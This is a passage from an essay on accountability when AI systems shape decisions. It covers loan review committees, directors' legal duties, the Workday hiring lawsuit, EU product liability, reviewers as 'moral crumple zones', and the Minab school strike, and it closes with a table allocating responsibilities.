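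The results vary a lot around the average, and only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's own performance. The experiments also measured people on set tasks, so they can't show how much a review process helps when a system fails in an unexpected way, for example after a faulty update.

Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI divided the work. This finding is exploratory, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. At the lender, members could check income documents and ask applicants about unusual circumstances, which would give the system better information for estimating the risk of default. But if members only supplied data and the system decided, the law would treat the decision as automated. The ICO's draft states that entering data for a system does not take a decision outside the rules.

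### Choosing between the two responses

The assessor can check whether the committee's own judgment on refusals is worth restoring. Independent underwriters read the 28 files in which a member first wanted to grant the loan but then accepted the system's recommendation to refuse it. Without knowing what the member or the system had decided, the underwriters would have granted 12 of the loans and refused 16.

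If the underwriters are right, the committee made 12 mistakes by following the system, but would have made 16 by keeping its first view. Telling members to trust themselves more would therefore make its decisions slightly worse. The disagreements are still useful, because they include 12 wrong refusals that the lender would otherwise have had no reason to examine.

A better redesign would have members record a first decision on every recommended refusal, and send each disagreement to a second member who sees neither the recommendation nor the first member's decision. At 40 minutes a file, 480 first readings would take 320 hours a quarter. If members disagreed as often as they did in the sample, 168 second readings would take another 112 hours. The total is six to seven hours a week for each of the five members. For these decisions to count as human, members would also need to be free to follow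 the second reading against the system.

The lender should then repeat the seeded-error test with new cases. If members caught 15 of 30 errors, the interval would be 33% to 67%, entirely above the earlier interval of 5% to 30%.

If the lender can't spare the time, or the system proves far more accurate than its staff, it should treat refusals as automated and apply the UK safeguards, including human intervention for applicants who ask for it. It must also assess the data protection risks if the process is likely to create a high risk for applicants. It can't rely on the new legal basis of "recognised legitimate interest". Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules do not apply to decisions made before 5 February 2026, so the stricter rules they replaced still cover any refusals the committee rubber-stamped in 2025.

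The right to human intervention will achieve little if an appeal goes back to the same member with the same recommendation on the screen. The committee caught none of the 15 wrong refusals under those conditions. Someone else should decide appeals, starting from the applicant's documents and any new evidence, and should see the recommendation only after reaching a first conclusion.

Appeals would also miss most mistakes. In the sample, the underwriters found 12 wrong refusals among 80, which suggests about 72 among the quarter's 480. If 5% of refused applicants appealed, as Cigna expected of its patients, there would be 24 appeals. Unless people with a good case were more likely to appeal, only about four of those would involve a wrong refusal. The lender should therefore also have underwriters decide 100 random refusals again each quarter, without seeing the system's recommendation. They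 would find about 15 more mistakes to correct, and a sudden increase in that number would be a sign that the system had changed.

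## Who is accountable when the AI has been deciding

Suppose the second lender's system wrongly recommends refusing a woman a loan, and a committee member approves the refusal without opening her file. "Who is accountable?" could mean who caused the refusal, who must compensate her for it, or who must explain it to her, and the answers can differ. The system's recommendation settled the result, but only people and organisations can be liable for it. The lender must explain the refusal, even if only its supplier knows how the system assessed her.

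### Directors in name only

Section 173 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires a director to "exercise independent judgment". Directors may take advice, but must decide for themselves whether to follow it. The section also allows them to act in a way that the company's constitution authorises, so a constitution might be able to permit delegation to AI, as Ashour suggests. Even then, directors would owe the company a separate duty of reasonable care.

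*Stacks Living Ltd v Balvinder Shergill* (2025) concerned a director who did nothing, whereas one who approves whatever an AI recommends has at least looked at the recommendation. Balvinder Shergill owned and ran Staffs Furnishing, a furniture retailer that owed the local council business rates. For three months in 2018, its only appointed director was his partner, Miranda Smith, who worked for the county council. Judge Greenwood accepted that Shergill had "somewhat prevailed upon" her to take the position. She took no part in the business, which Shergill continued to run as a de facto director.

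Smith was still liable. Irwin Mitchell's *The implications for directors' duties of the High Court's decision* (2025) reports that she had to contribute the amount by which the company's deficit grew between 31 July 2018 and her resignation in October. She also had to compensate the company for the disputed payments it made while she was a director. Greenwood considered reducing her contribution because of how she was appointed, but thought this would be unprincipled, since her ignorance of the company's affairs was part of her wrongdoing. A court can excuse directors who acted honestly and reasonably, but he held that complete inactivity is unreasonable by definition.

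On Douer and Meyer's measure, Smith's share of the company's decisions would have been zero. So a finding that an AI system has been deciding doesn't excuse the directors, and may be evidence against them. Greenwood relied on an earlier judgment that allows directors to delegate but gives them "a concomitant obligation to supervise the delegate".

The case does not establish how much supervision is enough. A director who questions an AI adviser's recommendations and sometimes asks for more evidence is in a much better position than Smith. Liability for wrongful trading arises only if a company becomes insolvent, so most boards that defer to an AI system will never face this claim.

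### Adopting an AI's recommendation in Australia

Bell examines several protections in Australia's Corporations Act and doubts that they would cover a director who simply adopts an AI's recommendation.

One protection for directors is that they are not responsible for what a delegate does if they had reasonable grounds to believe the delegate was reliable and competent. Directors cannot delegate to an AI system, but an employee might pass a task on to one. Suppose a board authorises its treasurer to invest spare cash, and the treasurer buys whatever a chatbot suggests. Bell asks whether the treasurer has to be competent at investing, at using AI, or at both. He also asks whether the board has in substance delegated to the chatbot, in which case the protection might not apply.

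Another provision presumes that directors acted reasonably when they relied on information or advice from employees, professional advisers or fellow directors. This applies only if they made an "independent assessment" of the advice. Bell questions how they could do this if nobody knows what data the advice is based on or how the system reached its conclusion.

For repeated decisions, part of the answer may be to test the results, as the first lender did with 1,000 past applications. A board can assess a system's record without understanding how the system works. Testing does not help much with a single decision to buy a competitor, because there is no comparable record to examine.

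The third protection, the business judgment rule, covers directors who decide in good faith and without a personal interest, inform themselves as far as they reasonably think appropriate, and rationally believe that the decision is in the company's best interests. Bell thinks it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopts an AI's recommendation could use this defence. Earlier judgments require a conscious decision and a belief with some arguable reasoning behind it.

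The reasoning does not have to be convincing. A director who studied the AI's arguments, found them persuasive and could defend them in her own words might therefore qualify for the defence, even if the decision turned out badly, but one who had never read them probably would not. Losing the defence would not automatically make her liable, because the claimant would still have to prove that she had failed to take reasonable care.

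Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, explain why courts might be less lenient with directors who defer to AI. Judges avoid second-guessing business decisions partly because they assume that directors mainly make those decisions themselves. The paper argues that this restraint is justified only if AI supports human judgment without replacing it. It also warns that the EU AI Act's documentation requirements could make oversight performative, because a board could have complete records of its AI system and still exercise no judgment about its recommendations.

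Directors could also face criticism for ignoring AI. Bell quotes the legal scholar Patrick O'Malley, who expects courts to ask whether a board used every generative AI tool that could have added value. Bell thinks a duty to consult everything available online may be too prescriptive, and would instead ask whether the directors had enough reliable information to make the decision.

Bell also describes a Delaware case, *Fortis Advisors v Krafton* (2026), in which a chief executive followed almost all of ChatGPT's recommendations. Krafton, a South Korean video game publisher, had bought a studio and agreed to pay a further $250 million if its games earned enough. The chief executive came to see this as a bad deal. Krafton's lawyers warned him that dismissing the studio's key employees would not remove the obligation to pay and could lead to a lawsuit, and he then consulted ChatGPT. The court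 found that dismissing the employees without valid cause and taking control of the studio broke the agreement. The AI's output became evidence at the trial even though the chief executive had deleted the chat logs.

Krafton's chief executive chose the goal himself, and went looking for other advice when his lawyers told him something he did not want to hear. An assessor who looked only at how often he followed ChatGPT would miss this, and might conclude that ChatGPT was the real decision maker. The case was about a contract, not directors' duties, but following a chatbot's plan gave Krafton no defence.

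### What *Bekier* said about AI in boardrooms

*ASIC v Bekier* (2026) was the first Australian judgment to comment on directors' use of AI, though the dispute was not about AI. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the companies regulator, had sued former directors and executives of the casino operator Star Entertainment. Justice Michael Lee found that the chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the general counsel, Paula Martin, had breached their duty of care. In a later judgment on penalties, the Federal Court of Australia said the case was about senior officers who failed to respond properly to legal and reputational risks.

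The claims against the non-executive directors failed. According to Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result*, the directors were entitled to rely on Bekier and Martin to tell them about serious risks, but neither did. The board papers contained some of the relevant information, but sometimes only in an appendix.

The directors had argued that nobody could expect them to read hundreds of pages before every meeting. Lee criticised this argument because a board can control how much information it receives. *AI and board reporting*, an article from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, reports that he compared modern board papers to "an electronic publishing project". He suggested that AI could relieve part of the problem if boards used it openly and in a principled way.

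Lee also said that any use of AI should be "controlled and transparent", and that boards would be prudent to adopt formal policies (as quoted in Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026, *The role of AI in corporate governance*). Analysing and understanding what management tells them remains a core part of the directors' job. These remarks are guidance, since Lee did not need them to decide the case.

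Suppose a director reads an AI summary of a 600-page set of board papers, and the summary omits a warning on page 480. Star's directors could rely on executives whose job included reporting such things. A summarising tool has no such duty and is well known to leave things out, so this director would find it harder to show that her reliance was reasonable. She would have a better defence if management had produced the summary with AI and presented it as its own work. Bell suggests that boards require management to disclose when it has used AI in a report, how it obtained the information and what it checked. Once management has disclosed this, directors can no longer say they did not know it.

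### A supplier as the employers' agent: *Mobley v Workday*

Outside the boardroom, the main question is whether the deployer, the provider or both should answer for a decision. An American lawsuit is testing this for recruitment software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday, which supplied the screening tools, for discrimination. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and was rejected every time. He once applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour.

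In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin allowed much of the case to continue. The federal laws Mobley relied on cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. Lin held that he had plausibly described Workday as an agent to which employers had delegated part of their hiring. EBG's *California district court rules that software vendor is subject to Title VII* quotes her reasoning that, on Mobley's account, the software took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than applying employers' criteria "in a rote way". Lin rejected a separate argument that Workday was an employment agency.

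Employers can't avoid liability by outsourcing their hiring, so holding the supplier responsible would not excuse its customers. Mobley doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate, because his remaining claims are for disparate impact, which means that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. According to BGOV's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she reasoned that common evidence could show whether the system disadvantaged older applicants, regardless of how much weight each employer gave its recommendations. In June 2026 she ruled on claims under Californian law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that an agent is directly liable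 under that law for its own part in discrimination, so Workday's liability does not depend on its customers'. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on another point (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse permission for wider class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday describing itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says its customers switch on and configure the disputed features, and their recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people who joined. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

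Workday maintains that its AI only advises. This could be true for one employer and false for another, because one recruiter may read every application while another opens only those at the top of the list. This is a good reason to examine employers separately before deciding who made the final choices. But if a tool consistently ranks older applicants lower, it may disadvantage them at many employers before any recruiter makes a choice, and common evidence could reveal this.

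Workday also points out, less persuasively, that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing anyway. A useful comparison would show how often similar applicants advanced with and without the feature.

### Defective software in the EU

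The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) provides another way to hold the provider liable. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the evidence makes likely. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to apply the directive, which covers products placed on the market after that date.

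A human reviewer's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. Suppose a hospital's defective system marks a patient as safe to wait, a nurse approves the recommendation without checking it, and the patient suffers a stroke. The manufacturer could not reduce the patient's compensation by blaming the nurse, though it might later recover part of the money from the hospital.

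A deployer can also become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a system outside the original manufacturer's control. Changing a setting the provider designed for customers to adjust probably would not count, but retraining the system for a new medical purpose might.

The directive would not help the woman who was wrongly refused a loan. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Claimants therefore still depend on data protection, discrimination and national law for many decisions that AI advisers influence, such as those about credit and jobs.

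### Whether a provider could be a shadow director

A company can be a shadow director, so an AI provider could in principle become one if a customer's board habitually followed the provider's system. But whoever gives the instruction is hard to identify when the customer has configured the system.

Suppose a retailer's board asks an AI system which shops to close. The head of strategy, who is not a director, has written a prompt telling the system to treat the next 12 months' cash flow as its top priority. Over two years the system makes 40 recommendations, and the board adopts 39 without discussion. The provider built the model but knows nothing about the shops.

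An assessor could run the 40 cases again, once with a neutral prompt and once with the original prompt on an older version of the provider's model. If the neutral prompt changed 28 recommendations and the older model changed three, most of the steering probably came from the head of strategy, which would make her a more plausible shadow director than the provider. She addressed her instructions to the software and not the board, but a communication's effect is what matters under *Deverell*, and the system passed her priorities on to the directors in every recommendation.

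The answer would be different if the directors had written the prompt themselves. They might still be neglecting their duties by approving everything, but they would be following their own priorities, at least in part.

A provider is a better candidate if it tailors the system to one company, sets the thresholds, receives reports on the company's affairs and changes the system in response. A provider that sells the same product to 500 retailers is a weaker candidate, because it gives none of them instructions about their own shops. In *Instant Access*, Mr Justice Morgan required instructions about the particular transaction in dispute. The maker of a general-purpose model has seldom given such instructions in any ordinary sense.

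The shadow-director theory also fails for most AI advisers because they advise staff, and the test concerns the board. A claimant would usually do better to argue that the provider acted as an agent, supplied a defective product or broke its contract. Bell also raises the possibility that a provider could be liable as an accessory to a director's breach of duty. In Australia, an accessory must generally know the essential facts, and a provider rarely knows what a customer's board does with the AI's advice.

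### Who has to explain the decision

The duty to explain does not depend on fault. Under the GDPR, a person refused a loan by an automated system can ask how the decision was reached, even if it was correct. A deployer can't answer without information from the provider, which is the gap that worried the court in SCHUFA. Its contract should therefore require the provider to supply the main factors behind each result, the system version and notice of any changes.

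Article 86 of the EU AI Act comes close to requiring the finding an assessor would make about whether the AI was the real decision maker. For many high-risk systems, it entitles people affected by a significant decision to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A lender would be giving a false explanation if it said "our staff decide every application" when staff only approve the AI's refusals in bulk. As with the Act's other rules on high-risk systems, anyone relying on this right should first check when it applies.

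Explaining a decision does not compensate the person it affected, and the person who explains it does not admit liability by doing so. A customer service employee may have to explain a refusal that she did not make and could not have prevented. She needs access to the record, and her employer should not treat her as the decision maker just because her name is on the letter.

### Reviewers and the moral crumple zone

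The committee member who approved the refusal is easy to blame because her name is in the log. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in this position to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which many accounts explained by emphasising the pilots' errors. Elish also points to automation that gave pilots little practice at flying by hand, then returned control to them in an emergency.

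An employer may give reviewers of AI recommendations 45 seconds for a check that takes six minutes, then discipline them for missing a forged payslip. Outsiders may blame the reviewers too, as participants did in the loan-processing experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues.

However, excusing reviewers could reward inattention. If "the AI decided" is always a defence, a reviewer who reads nothing has a better excuse than one who reads the file and makes an honest mistake. Reviewers would also have less reason to report that their workload made checking impossible. Shaw and Nave's experiment with payment and feedback suggests that attention responds to incentives, though it does not show that the threat of punishment would work equally well.

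Both arguments are sound, and which one applies depends on what the reviewer could have done. In the worked case, the files contained enough evidence to catch most of the seeded errors. If a committee member had 40 minutes for such a file and the authority to override the AI, but approved the file without opening it, her employer could fairly hold her responsible. If a manager had given her 45 seconds and ignored two complaints about the time limit, the manager would bear most of the responsibility.

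A reviewer who ticks "I have reviewed this application" without opening it is still responsible for creating a false record, however little time she had. The employer should let reviewers mark a case "not reviewed" without penalty, which would also show how many decisions the AI was making alone.

Directors have a weaker claim than junior reviewers to be in a crumple zone, because they can usually change the workload, replace the system or resign. A junior reviewer has to work within a process that someone else designed.

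### Legal personhood for AI

Some scholars would make the AI system legally responsible. Companies are legal persons although they have no minds, so legal personhood does not require consciousness. If several firms contributed to a system and nobody could prove which one caused the harm, a claimant could sue the system, and a fund or insurance policy would cover the damages. Bell notes that the EU has considered electronic personhood, and cites Nadia Banteka's proposal for a flexible scale instead of a yes-or-no status.

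Giving an AI system legal personhood would add little that compulsory insurance could not provide as a way of compensating people for bad decisions. The money would still have to come from people or companies, and a legislator could protect claimants just as well by requiring deployers or providers to carry the same insurance, without giving the system any legal status. Personhood might also let a company put a risky system into a separate legal shell with too little money to pay claims. Whether an AI system could one day deserve legal protection for its own sake is a different question.

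### The Minab school strike

These questions are harder to answer when the evidence is secret. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that cited US officials and blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

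Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision but did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

Amodei's statement is about formal authority and does not establish whether the person who approved the strike could have discovered that the building was a school. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but this does not show how long each review took, because many teams may have worked in parallel and planners may have examined some targets long before.

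Each explanation in the press would make different people responsible. If the intelligence was out of date, the people who maintained the target records have to explain why. If someone ignored a warning, it matters who received it and whether they could have stopped the strike. If approvers relied too much on AI, investigators should also examine the commanders who set the pace. An approver who saw only old images and had no time to ask for new ones could easily become a crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

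To find out what the AI contributed, an investigator would need to know whether it proposed the target or only displayed one that people had chosen, what the approver saw, and how long the approval took. The public evidence does not establish these facts, so we cannot conclude from it either that the AI chose the school or that it played no part.

### Allocating duties before something goes wrong

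Because liability varies between countries and kinds of harm, an organisation should allocate its own duties in advance. It should give the most responsibility to the people who control each part of the process, because only they can correct it. It should also consider what people knew or could have found out by asking. If people save money through faster decisions, that is a reason to make them pay for checks and compensation, even if nobody can prove they were careless.

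The table proposes such an allocation. It does not replace any legal duty, and the organisation should adjust it if its arrangements differ. If someone has a duty without the matching control, the organisation should either give them that control or move the duty to someone who has it.

| Who | What they control | What they know or could find out | How they benefit | What they should be responsible for |
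|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | Whether to use the system, and the resources for review | Test results, complaints and management's use of AI | The company's performance, and often their pay | Setting a policy, supervising it and making the board's own decisions |
| The deployer | The purpose, workload and appeals process | How its staff use the advice, and what happens to the people affected | Cheaper and faster decisions | Explaining decisions, correcting mistakes and compensating people |
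| Managers who configure the system | Prompts, thresholds and review-time targets | Why they chose those settings, and whether reviewers can keep up | Meeting their own targets | Testing and recording their choices, and acting on warnings |
| Front-line reviewers | Their own checks and decisions, within the time allowed | What is in the file, and whether they read it | Usually little beyond their wages | Honest review, honest records and reporting when they cannot check |
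| The provider | The model, its default settings and updates | Known errors, test results and changes between versions | Sales, and sometimes data from customers | Fixing defects, disclosing limitations and supplying the information needed for explanations |
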